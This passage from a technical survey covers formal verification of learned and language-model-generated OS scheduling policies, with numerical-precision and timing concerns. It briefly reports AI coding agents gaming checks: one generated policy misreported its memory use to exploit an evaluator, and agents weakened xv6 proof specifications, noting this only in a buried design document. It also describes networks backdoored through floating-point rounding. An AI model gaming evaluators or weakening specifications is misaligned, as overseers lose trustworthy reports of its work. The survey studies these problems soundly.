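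With a target of 100 milliseconds, Galileo reduced violations by more than 98% in a hotel-booking application and by 49% to 76% in a social network, but it used up to 22% more processor cores. Most of the improvement remained when Saxena and colleagues removed the shield, so the training itself had improved the policy. The request limiter did less well, reducing violations by between almost nothing and 60% while admitting 35% to 40% fewer requests on average.

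Galileo's certificates cover a simplified model of the application, not the neural network's weights. In more than 250 hours of tests, its bounds held in 93% to 97% of the conditions examined for changes of up to 5%, and in 75% to 93% for larger changes. This is useful for a web service, but a bound that fails a few times in a hundred cannot support a claim about a hard real-time task.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

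Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), lists 13 tools and networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with splitting. One set of problems comes from computer systems, including database indexes and the choice of video quality, and uses networks with 33,000 to 37 million parameters.

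Kernel policies are usually much smaller. The version of Aurora that Amir and colleagues verified has 30 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and about 1,500 parameters. LinnOS, the storage predictor, has fewer than 10,000. The network in C3 has two layers of 256 neurons, with about 65,000 weights between them. A policy that must answer within microseconds cannot be very large, which also makes it easier to verify. Decision trees are even easier to verify, because each path through a tree corresponds to a simple set of inputs. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 paths, so a tool can check them all. Language models, with billions of parameters, are far outside the competition's range.

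However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The network with 138 million parameters is an image classifier, and verifying an image classifier typically means checking whether small changes to one particular picture could change its answer. The competition set 18 such problems for this network, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each, and possibly no tool solved them all. A kernel policy is a smaller network but harder to verify, because it needs a property that holds over a large part of its input space.

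Networks in problems about systems that run over time are even smaller. The competition's networks for proving a controller's stability have 275 parameters and six inputs. Its networks for safety certificates for control systems have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. For policies that interact with their surroundings, these networks are a better indication of what verification can currently handle than the image classifier.

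The tools are also becoming more useful for operating systems. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involved running the same network more than once. The new version can express such properties, including monotonicity and properties of sequences of decisions. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with about 13,000 parameters.

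Engineers also have to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program, and a false proof could be worse than none. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The runner-up, vibecheck, took two months of work with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a language model. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as true after sampling the network's outputs, and its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. Engineers preparing a safety case would need to rule out such tools and have the others' results independently confirmed.

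### From one decision to the whole system

The main objection to these proofs is that a property of each decision may guarantee little about the system as a whole. A controller that never changed its congestion window would satisfy all three of Canopy's properties, because it would not grow the window after long delays, shrink it after short ones or react to measurement errors. But it could leave a fast link almost unused forever.

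Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, found large failures of this kind by searching for network conditions in which a learned controller did much worse than a conventional one. In one case, a controller called Sage reacted so strongly to occasional packet losses on a fast link that it sent 94% less data than BBR, a conventional algorithm. In the worst cases they found, three learned controllers fell 43% to 64% short of the achievable performance. One of these was Pensieve, which chooses video quality. In 2021, Amir and colleagues had proved that the same design responds correctly to a poor connection under certain assumptions, but their proof did not rule out bad decisions in other situations.

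Hè and colleagues consider full verification impractical for such controllers. To prove how much data Sage would send, engineers would need a mathematical model of its neural network, the Linux kernel's timing, the queues along the route and the changing capacity of the link, over hundreds of round trips. Instead, they turn the failures they find into simple rules that correct the controller at run time. These rules reduced the performance gaps by 79% to 85% in the first round. This method can find serious failures, but it cannot prove that none remain.

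Amir and colleagues' work on Aurora partly answers the objection. Their theorem that the sending rate eventually rises would rule out a controller that never changes anything. It also needs no detailed model of the internet, because it covers every network that keeps producing the stated readings. But joining more copies of the neural network quickly increases the computation needed. Verifying a scheduler that decides every millisecond would require 20 copies to cover one 20 ms cycle, and even five copies of Aurora's small network took hours.

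An invariant can avoid the extra copies. Take tasks A and B from the three-task example and suppose that inference runs on another core. Every millisecond, the model picks A or B to run, and soft tasks run only when both have finished. Engineers could try to prove this property of a single decision, where slack is again the time that A can still wait:

whenever A is unfinished and has less than 1 ms of slack, the network scores A above B

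If A has at least 1 ms of slack, the model can run B for a millisecond without making A late. If A has less, the model runs A, and the slack stays the same. The slack never falls below zero, so A always meets its deadline. B does too, because A and B together need only the first 10 ms and soft tasks cannot delay them. The verifier needs to examine only one copy of the network, but the guarantee holds however long the system runs.

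This method suits scheduling better than congestion control because the kernel tracks deadlines and how much time each task has used. The proof still relies on assumptions about the workload, such as worst-case execution times. But the filter from the earlier example, which calculates the remaining time, could enforce the same rule. For hard deadlines, proving a property of the model therefore adds little unless the safe choices are too complicated for a filter to check. It is more useful for soft tasks and for properties such as monotonicity, where a filter is impractical or impossible.

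### Loose bounds and incomplete coverage

The small network above needed only one split, but larger ones can need far too many. Splitting each of Aurora's 30 inputs in half would create more than a billion cases. A verifier can choose its splits carefully and use linear bounds, but it will still run out of time on some networks. For larger networks, some tools also offer guarantees that hold only with a stated probability, which are less useful for a hard task.

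Engineers can make a model easier to verify by using fewer inputs, a smaller network or a decision tree, or by training with certificates as Canopy does. All of these may reduce performance. When Canopy's designers raised the weight of the verifier's score from 0.25 to 0.75, delays fell by 42%, but the controller used 10.1% less of the link's capacity. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in robotics, where the complexity that makes learned policies capable also makes it harder to establish confidence in them. Kernel policies face less of this conflict because they have to be small and fast anyway.

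A proof that covers only some inputs can still be useful if the kernel can check whether an input is covered. Suppose a model must never throttle a queue that is less than 10% full, and engineers prove this for queues below 8%, but the verifier runs out of time on the rest. The kernel can use a conventional rule between 8% and 10% and the model everywhere else, which takes two comparisons to check. But if the model takes many inputs, the proved region may consist of thousands of separate pieces, and checking whether an input falls in one of them could take longer than running the model.

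A proof about a trained model applies only when its assumptions hold. Amir and colleagues' result for Pensieve assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. If a download takes 20 seconds, the theorem doesn't apply, so a system that depends on the theorem needs a fallback. Retraining the model or rounding its weights also requires a new proof.

Partial coverage is hardest to accept when engineers measure it by sampling. The percentages for C3 describe decisions in 22 test patterns, so a new pattern could produce many more unproved decisions. A safety case needs a set of inputs fixed in advance, a proof that covers all of them, and a safe response to any other input.

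## The case for learning offline and shipping ordinary code with a proof

If a proof covers only some of a network's inputs, engineers need another policy for the rest. Some researchers would avoid this problem by using learning only during development and shipping a short conventional program, which engineers can read and verify with existing tools.

Suppose that, for the three-task example (A needs 2 ms in every 10 and B needs 8 ms in every 20), a search during development finds that soft work should run as early as possible. The shipped program could apply this rule every millisecond:

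1. If A is ready, run A.
2. Otherwise, if B is unfinished and has less than 1 ms of slack, run B.
3. Otherwise, run a soft task if one is ready, or B if none is.

B's slack already accounts for the work A has to do before B's deadline. The proof starts with A, which always runs first and so finishes within 2 ms. A soft task runs only when B has at least 1 ms of slack, and it uses 1 ms, so B's slack never falls below zero and B finishes on time. The system also no longer spends 1 ms in every 10 on inference, so soft tasks get 8 ms in every 20 instead of 6, minus the very short time the rule takes to run.

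### Distilling a network into a decision tree

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Engineers run a neural network, record its choice in each situation it encounters, and fit a decision tree to the records. But the tree's small mistakes can lead it into situations that the records do not cover.

VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree make the decisions while the network labels each situation with the choice it would have made. The method then retrains the tree on the larger set of examples, giving more weight to situations where a wrong choice leads to much worse results. On small control problems, the trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers proved that one tree could never lose a simplified version of Pong. Metis, a 2020 system, turned learned networking policies into trees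 with almost no loss of performance.

Trees can lose performance because each comparison usually involves only one input. Suppose a network serves the longer of two queues, with lengths x and z between 0 and 1. Its decision boundary is the diagonal x = z, which a tree has to approximate with steps. A tree of depth 4 can divide x into eight strips and use one threshold for z in each. If all pairs of lengths are equally likely, the tree's output differs from the network's for 1 pair in 32. Each extra level halves the error but doubles the size of the tree. If engineers supply x − z as an input, one comparison is enough.

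The errors in this example do little harm because they occur when the queues are almost equal. But an error near the boundary where A has 1 ms of slack could cause a missed deadline. Engineers therefore have to prove the deadline property for the tree itself, however closely it imitates the network.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write the program directly, without a network to imitate. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a system that searches for such programs. The user supplies a template for the function to write, a checker that rejects rule-breaking code, and an evaluator that scores the rest. In the main experiment, a language model wrote 25 candidates per round for 20 rounds, and each new prompt included the two best programs so far.

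The experiment concerned caching, where a policy decides which stored item to discard. Each of eight searches used one recorded workload and produced a program that matched or beat all 14 established policies tested on that workload. The programs beat every established policy on between 14% and 64% of the other workloads in the same collection. The eight searches cost about $7 in model fees.

Dwivedula and colleagues also generated 100 policies for controlling network congestion in the Linux kernel and checked them with the kernel's eBPF verifier. The verifier accepted 63 at the first attempt and another 19 after the language model revised them using the error messages. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic and missing checks for division by zero. The policies that ran used between 23% and 98% of a test link's capacity, so passing the verifier did not mean that a policy performed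 well. The researchers did not try PolicySmith on processor scheduling.

MorphSched, by Zhang and colleagues, generates processor schedulers. These are hard to write because a sched_ext scheduler usually has one part in the kernel and another in a user process, and the two must agree on the data they share. MorphSched first measures a workload under the default Linux scheduler to set a target. A language model then writes a plan that lists scheduling events and the response to each, followed by the interface between the two parts. MorphSched freezes this interface before the model writes each part separately. It then checks both parts against the interface, compiles them, submits the kernel part to the eBPF verifier, loads the scheduler and runs the workload.

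If the code fails, the model repairs it, and MorphSched returns to an earlier version when repairs accumulate. If the code works but misses its target, the model changes the plan, often by combining parts of earlier plans.

A model that had to optimise only one program's speed could simply starve everything else. MorphSched therefore measures two shortfalls. For a program where delay matters, let L be its 99th-percentile latency and L* the target. Let T be the throughput of the background work, T₀ its throughput under the default scheduler, and ρ the fraction it must keep:

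foreground shortfall = max(0, (L − L*)/L*)
background shortfall = max(0, (ρT₀ − T)/T₀)

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if both are zero. In one generated plan, ρ was 85%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 120 combinations of machine, program and background load. The generated schedulers beat the Linux default in every one, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. In 24 cases examined in detail, MorphSched needed 69 attempts in total, of which 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier and 33 missed their targets. Hand-written sched_ext schedulers sometimes did better than the generated ones. With a processor-heavy background load, MorphSched cut the 99th-percentile latency of the Redis database from 10.1 to 6.4 ms, but two hand-written schedulers cut it further.

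One generated scheduler recognises Redis by name and gives it a temporary boost when it wakes. It also recognises stress-ng, the program that supplied the background load in the experiment, and lowers its priority while Redis is active. In that test, Redis's 99th-percentile latency fell by 23% and stress-ng kept 89% of its throughput. The scheduler would not lower the priority of a different background program, so the gain might not carry over to a real server. An engineer could spot this limitation in a minute by reading the code, but would find it much harder to spot in a network's weights.

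These results are strong for ordinary servers, but they provide little evidence about hard real-time tasks. Goel and colleagues point out that benchmarks cannot guarantee worst-case performance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MorphSched's checks "are not a formal correctness proof".

### What the eBPF verifier guarantees

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) explains that the eBPF verifier follows the paths through a program and tracks the values each register and memory location could hold. Suppose a program reads a number from memory and uses it as an index into an array of eight entries. The number could be anything, so the verifier rejects the program. If the program first checks that the number is between 0 and 7, the verifier narrows the range on that path and accepts the program. The verifier has strict limits on time and memory, so it can reject safe programs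 it cannot analyse within them.

For a scheduler, the verifier also rejects unbounded loops, locks that the program never releases, and incorrect calls to kernel functions. An accepted policy should therefore not corrupt kernel memory or get stuck inside a call. The limit on its instructions does not establish a worst-case execution time, because the same instructions can take longer when data are missing from the cache.

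The verifier also does not check whether the policy chooses sensible tasks. Suppose a scheduler puts every ready task in a queue but takes out only those that belong to Redis. Each call is short and uses memory correctly, so the verifier accepts the policy. Every other task it manages then waits until the stall watchdog removes the scheduler.

Even the memory-safety guarantee depends on the verifier, which is a complicated program. FOSDEM's *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier* notes that repeated verifier bugs have let malicious applications escape their containers and gain extra privileges. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) describes Agni, a tool that proves parts of the verifier correct. A 2025 series of experimental patches, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, instead moves the hard reasoning out of the kernel. The kernel sends a condition it cannot settle to a user process,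 which searches for a proof that the kernel then only has to check.

### Languages and interfaces that make proofs easier

Language models make more kinds of mistakes when they can change more of the system. In *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent wrote ten cache policies with full access to the surrounding code. Four policies changed counters they should only have read. Another could free the same memory twice, a serious bug that the tests did not trigger. In a separate search, the best-scoring policy exploited the evaluator by reporting 16 bytes of data per cached object when it used up to 40, so the cache stored more than its capacity allowed.

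In the Vulcan system, the language model may write only a function that scores candidates or calculates one number. Trusted code keeps the history and carries out the decision. The model writes in Anvil, a language with no pointers, arrays, memory allocation, recursion or unbounded loops. Every valid Anvil program is therefore memory-safe and guaranteed to finish, provided the trusted functions it calls are too.

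These restrictions need not reduce performance. In one test, the task was to choose when to run jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. With the same search budget, Vulcan's policy saved 1.7 times as much money as a policy found by an unrestricted search. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that the smaller search space helped. They list processor scheduling as a suitable use for Vulcan but have not tested it.

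Anvil's guarantees do not cover which task should run. Ipanema, a 2020 language for writing multicore schedulers, addresses work conservation, the property that no core idles while tasks wait. Fixing violations of this property in Linux once made a scientific program run 138 times faster. The Ipanema compiler translates each policy into C code for the kernel and a second version for a theorem prover.

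The difficulty is that cores look for work at the same time. A core chooses which core to take a task from without locking anything, so the task may be gone by the time it acts. Suppose three cores have 0, 1 and 2 tasks, and the rule lets a core take a task from any core with at least two. The first and second cores both choose the third. If the second takes the task first, the loads become 0, 2 and 1. In the next round the third core can take the task back, and this can repeat forever while the first core stays idle.

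A better rule lets a core take a task only from a core with at least two more tasks than itself. The second core can no longer interfere, so the first gets a task and the loads become 1, 1 and 1. A proof that this always works uses the sum of the differences in load between every pair of cores. Each successful move reduces this sum by at least 2, and the sum cannot fall below zero. An attempt can fail only because another core's move succeeded first, so if no tasks arrive or leave, the number of failures is limited and eventually no core is idle while another has two tasks. Ipanema's published proof uses a relaxed definition of work conservation that allows tasks to arrive and leave during balancing.

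In May 2026, Dwivedi proposed writing BPF programs in Rust and proving them with Verus, a verification tool for that language. The proposal includes a proof of work conservation for a scheduler. Every scheduler callback is built from the operations push, which adds a ready task, and pop, which finds work for a core. Each operation carries a proof obligation. In an illustrative model with one shared queue, the invariant is that either the queue is empty or no core is idle.

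| Operation | Situation before | Obligation | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A core is idle, so the queue is empty | Give the task to an idle core | The queue stays empty |
| Push | No core is idle | Add the task to the queue | No core becomes idle |
| Pop | A task is waiting, so no core is idle | Give the core a waiting task | The core stays busy |
| Pop | The queue is empty | Let the core go idle | The queue stays empty |

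The callbacks use push when a task wakes, pop when a task blocks, and both when a time slice ends, pushing the current task and then popping the next one. Each operation preserves the invariant, so every callback does too, whatever rule the policy uses to choose among waiting tasks. A language model could rewrite that rule without anyone redoing the proof.

Dwivedi's proof uses a simplified scheduler state. The one-queue model above omits tasks restricted to certain cores, cores that real-time tasks have taken over, and the delay before an idle core wakes. It also treats each operation as a single step, while a real kernel runs callbacks on several cores at once. Each of these details can make the invariant false or harder to preserve. For example, if the only waiting task is not allowed to run on the only idle core, that core has to stay idle and the property needs a new definition.

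The tools are also unfinished. *Rust-BPF updates* (Starovoitov, October 2026), a conference abstract, reported that supporting all of Rust had required rethinking how the eBPF verifier processes instructions, and that a more fundamental rewrite was still necessary.

### Verifying Linux's own load balancer

Ipanema requires developers to write new schedulers. Two of its designers later worked with a colleague on verifying existing Linux code (Lawall, Nishimura and Lozi, 2024). *Should We Balance?* examines a function that decides whether a core should start moving tasks between cores. Several cores could attempt this at once, so the function normally selects one of them, preferably an idle one.

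They kept the original C code, wrote simple stand-ins for the functions it calls, and used Frama-C, an established verification tool, to check the code against a specification. They ignored concurrency and some memory errors to concentrate on the algorithm. Their talk from the same year, *Towards Verification of Linux Kernel Code*, explains that existing tools already look for common mistakes such as a missing unlock, while what counts as an error in an algorithm depends entirely on its purpose.

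Because Linux changes often, a proof can quickly go out of date, so the team also studied whether they could maintain the specification as the function changed. A later talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference cited this work among case studies in which proofs had uncovered real bugs. The team then moved on to a function that searches for an idle core. *Understanding Linux Kernel Code through Formal Verification* (2025) says that the scheduler's complexity is out of control and that very few kernel developers understand it.

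This work has verified individual functions but not the whole scheduler. The main file of Linux's default scheduler has more than 10,000 lines, while MorphSched's generated schedulers have hundreds. They should therefore be much easier to verify, although Zhang and colleagues have not tried.

### How AI has changed the cost of proof

AI agents have recently made proofs of whole kernels much cheaper. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, on a detailed model of eight-core RISC-V hardware. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years for a kernel of similar size, although its theorem was different.

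The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and supporting code, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. The main theorem covers the kernel and a few programs that run on it. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the only permitted output is "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The theorem covers every way the cores can interleave their work, as well as interrupts and power failures. The proof also applies to the compiled binary, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

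The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, including one in the scheduler. The scheduler could turn interrupts back on between finding no ready task and putting the core to sleep. If an interrupt woke a task at that moment, the core could go to sleep even though that task was ready to run.

The theorem covers only safety. It restricts what the system may output but does not require any output, so a scheduler that never ran a task could satisfy it. It also doesn't cover deadlines. Using xv6 for hard real-time tasks would require further proofs of starvation freedom and schedulability.

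People still did much of the difficult work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 6,058 prompts totalling about 160,000 words. They found that the agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency. Several times they had to discard an agent's work and give it a more precise goal, after it had spent days producing more and more lemmas without making progress.

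*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses language models to look for bugs without producing a proof. The system describes in ordinary English what each function should do. A language model then reasons through the code to see whether it matches the description, and the system tries to confirm each suspected bug with a test.

FM-Agent analysed four AI-written systems with 277,000 lines of code in about two days and found 522 new bugs, including 23 in a 15,000-line operating system kernel. Ding and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee soundness, so it can miss bugs, and it does not handle concurrent code. It proves no theorem about the four systems. It could help engineers find faults in a generated scheduler before they attempt a proof, but it could not replace the proof in a safety case.

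### Weak specifications and policies that cannot adapt

Generated code may satisfy a weak specification in an unwanted way, so a proof is only as useful as its specification. In the push and pop model, suppose the policy always picks the task that arrived most recently. No core is ever idle while a task waits, so the proof succeeds. But if new tasks keep arriving, the oldest one may never run. MorphSched's background requirement has a similar gap because it measures total background throughput, so one task could starve while the others made up the difference.

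Agents can also weaken specifications. Early in the xv6 project, they sometimes changed a function's intended behavior to make the proof easier. More seriously, the theorem that files survive a crash assumed for a time that every reboot began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The theorem was true, so Rocq accepted it, but it was useless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

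Supporters of this approach can reply that the specification is much smaller than the proof. For xv6's main theorem, reviewers need to check about 4,600 lines of definitions and the official hardware model of about 21,000 lines, but not the proof. Developers also find many errors in intermediate specifications because those errors prevent the parts of the proof from fitting together. *verification of linux kernel code*, a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM developer conference, makes a similar point. A bad specification will often fail to match the code, which forces the developer to look again, but a wrong specification that matches wrong code can still go unnoticed.

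FM-Agent reduces the risk that a specification repeats the code's mistakes by working out what a function should do partly from how other code uses it. One compiler function wrongly rejected the C keyword "nullptr". A specification based only on that function's code repeated the mistake, while one based also on its callers exposed it. This helps with internal functions, but only people can decide system requirements, such as whether a braking task must finish in 10 ms or 20 ms.

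Engineers can write one specification for schedulers and use it for every candidate. They can test the specification with deliberately bad schedulers, such as one that always runs the newest task. A specification that accepts that scheduler needs a starvation bound. If the specification is good, engineers only have to review the requirements once, even if a language model generates hundreds of policies. A certifier may still ask why the proof-checking tools deserve trust.

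A fixed program also cannot learn about a new workload. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest generating a replacement offline and running the old policy, with reduced performance, until the replacement is ready. Each replacement needs a new proof, but AI may make this practical. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated xv6's source code, AI agents typically repaired the proof in 35 minutes, although one update that changed a specification took 12 hours.

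These delays are acceptable for a server whose workload changes every few weeks, but not for a robot that turns into a crowded street. Engineers could prepare several proved programs in advance and switch between them, but they would also have to prove that each switch is safe.

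## Whether a proof holds on the running machine

A proof about a scheduling policy applies to a model of the machine. The real machine can differ from that model in its arithmetic, its timing and the work it receives. When it does, the theorem is still true of the model but may not hold for the system in the vehicle. The four approaches depend to different degrees on the model being accurate in these respects.

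### Rounded numbers

Many neural network verifiers model networks using real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Processors usually store 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, and round the result of every operation. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a processor working in 32 bits gets 0 because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice leaves it at 2⁵³, but adding the two 1s first gives 2⁵³ + 2 (Szász 2026, *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*). A GPU may add numbers in a different order from a CPU. Szász's group used sums like these to build networks with backdoors, which behave correctly in the environment the verifier assumes but misbehave in another. By February 2026 the group had written a verifier that bounds these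 differences, but had not yet published it.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked image classifiers that an exact verifier had declared robust. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it, found the nearby image that came closest to changing the classifier's answer, and made tiny random changes to its pixels until rounding changed the answer. They repeated this for five implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs, and had to search for counterexamples separately for each. Testing on a development computer could therefore miss a failure that occurs on the target machine. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* showed that an attacker who designs the network can exploit the same rounding errors.

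It is less clear how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. It certifies an input when the winning score leads every other by more than L·ε, where ε is the largest change allowed in the input and L limits how fast the lead can shrink. For three normally trained networks, a search found false certificates only when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none at the values used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3.

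Murray then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certified images had false certificates. After the same change to a network for colour photographs, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

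A standard formula explains why. As *TAO* (2025) sets out, if a processor adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most

γ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. The bound depends on the sizes of the terms, so large terms increase it even if they cancel. For 256 terms whose sizes add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0015.

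Engineers can allow for this error in the property they prove. For example, a network may be required to score task A above task B whenever A has less than 1 ms of slack. If each score comes from a sum like the one above, the verifier should prove that A's score exceeds B's by more than 0.003, so that the two errors together cannot reverse the order. The margin must be larger to cover errors from earlier layers and from the multiplications. Murray's method calculates the total error for a whole network and certifies an input only if the margin covers it. This takes milliseconds per input. Murray proved the method correct in the Rocq proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

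Properties that compare two inputs need a tolerance as well. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of sigmoid (S-shaped) functions because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic it always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A verifier that ignored rounding could therefore prove a resource manager monotonic when the shipped code is not. A drop this small would rarely matter to a scheduler, but the property in the safety case should allow for it, because the theorem is false without a tolerance.

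### Integer inference

A network that uses only whole numbers avoids most of these problems. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines a fixed-point format in which a number with b bits, f of them after the binary point, has the form n/2^f, where n is a whole number from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. With 8 bits and f = 6, a weight of 0.3 becomes 19/64, or about 0.297.

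Integer addition gives the same answer in any order as long as nothing overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so 256 of them add up to at most about 4.2 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit register that can hold more than 2 billion. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes learned controllers that use integer arithmetic. After each layer, the hardware reduces the sums to a few bits by comparing them with stored thresholds. Only converting the input requires floating point, and a kernel policy can often avoid even that because queue lengths and waiting times are already whole numbers.

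Rounding the weights changes the network, so engineers must either verify the integer network directly or prove the property for the original with a margin and then bound how far the two networks can differ. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) takes the second approach. It uses zonotopes, which are sets that record which errors come from the same source, so errors that cancel do not inflate the bound as they would with plain intervals.

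*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) is more pessimistic, claiming that moving a verified network to embedded hardware breaks the guarantee and that the known remedies, including fixed-point networks, are far too inefficient for practical use. The claim about inefficiency may be true of large vision models, but it is hard to accept for a kernel policy with a few thousand weights.

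If a policy has very few inputs, engineers can test every combination of input values instead of using a verifier. Three 8-bit inputs have about 16.8 million combinations, which the target processor could run in under three minutes at 10 microseconds each. Four inputs would take 12 hours, five would take about four months, and 30 would take far too long to be practical. Such a test covers the arithmetic and the compiler together, provided that the code keeps no memory of earlier decisions.

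### Trusting the verifier and the code

For larger networks, engineers depend on a verifier that is a complicated program using floating-point numbers. Some verifiers can produce a proof for a simpler program to check, but that checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the built-in checker of Marabou, a well-known verifier, is a C++ program that also uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since produced a certified checker, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the first for neural network verification.

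Checkable proofs can be extremely large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that verifiers have to turn off some optimisations to produce them. It proposes splitting the proof into two parts, one showing that a simplified network has the property and the other showing that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs but adds 7% to 20% to running time. These drawbacks should not stop a team that verifies one small policy before a release.

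The property also has to hold for the code that runs the network. General tools for verifying C programs model floating-point arithmetic and memory exactly, but Manino and colleagues conclude that they are not ready for neural networks. They tested eight tools on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3% and none for the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool reported ten unsafe programs as safe. Another, ESBMC, gave correct answers for 162 programs and no wrong ones.

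*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes certification in aviation easier by turning a trained network into plain C that follows the network's description layer by layer. The generated code's outputs are very close to those of the training software, which is a weaker result than a proof that they are equal. For an integer network they could be exactly equal, and a verified compiler such as CompCert could then preserve that equality in the binary.

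Rounding most weakens the case for proving properties of the trained model, because that approach relies on the exact order of the network's scores. A proof that holds for any output is unaffected, since rounding can only change which output the model produces. Programs that a language model writes offline usually compare whole numbers, so rounding seldom matters there. To settle the question for trained models, someone would have to convert one real kernel policy to integers, prove a useful property of it with a checked proof, and extend that proof to the binary. Each step has been done separately for networks of roughly the right size.

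### How engineers bound inference time

A worst-case execution time tool analyzes compiled code to find the slowest path through the program. It uses the maximum number of passes through each loop and the longest time each instruction can take, given the possible states of the caches and the processor's pipeline. Networks with fixed layer sizes suit this method because they perform the same number of operations for every input. The learned congestion controller Aurora has about 1,500 weights. If multiplying by each weight and adding the result takes at most 10 cycles, inference takes at most about 15 microseconds on a 1 GHz processor, plus the time to fetch the weights.

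Using whole numbers also helps with timing analysis. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) analysed small networks on Patmos, a processor built for predictable timing. It warns that timing analysis of floating-point code becomes inaccurate without a suitable library, because the duration of those calculations is hard to predict.

On most commercial chips, the difficulty is the hardware model. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated an execution-time bound for each layer of an image network and added the bounds up. Their analysis tool did not support the chip they were using, so they computed the bounds for a simpler Arm processor. The bounds indicate that spreading the network over four cores should save about 8%, and measurements on the real chip showed a similar saving. But the bounds do not establish how long inference can take on that chip. One layer took about 500,000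 cycles in nine of ten measured runs and far longer in the other, so a team that stopped after nine runs might have missed the slow one.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues also used a safety margin to account for the effect of other cores, which they left out of the analysis. The margin needs a basis, and measurements suggest that it must be large.

### Interference between cores

Cores on the same chip usually share a large cache, a bus and the memory controller, so a program on one core can slow down one on another even if neither breaks any rule. Engineers measure this slowdown as a ratio. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) times each program alone and then beside stress programs that flood a section of the cache or saturate the bus and memory, and divides the second time by the first. It uses the results to find the parts of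 the code that slow down most.

*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) measured how much vision programs slowed down on three recent Arm chips while a memory-intensive program ran on another core. The chips can divide the shared cache between cores. The table shows the worst slowdown of an object-tracking program on the Rockchip RK3568, by what the other program was doing and how much of the cache was reserved for the tracker.

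| Other program's activity | Cache not divided | Tracker has a quarter | Tracker has half | Tracker has three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Changing single bytes | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Prefetching | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Writing whole lines | 1.59 | 2.80 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

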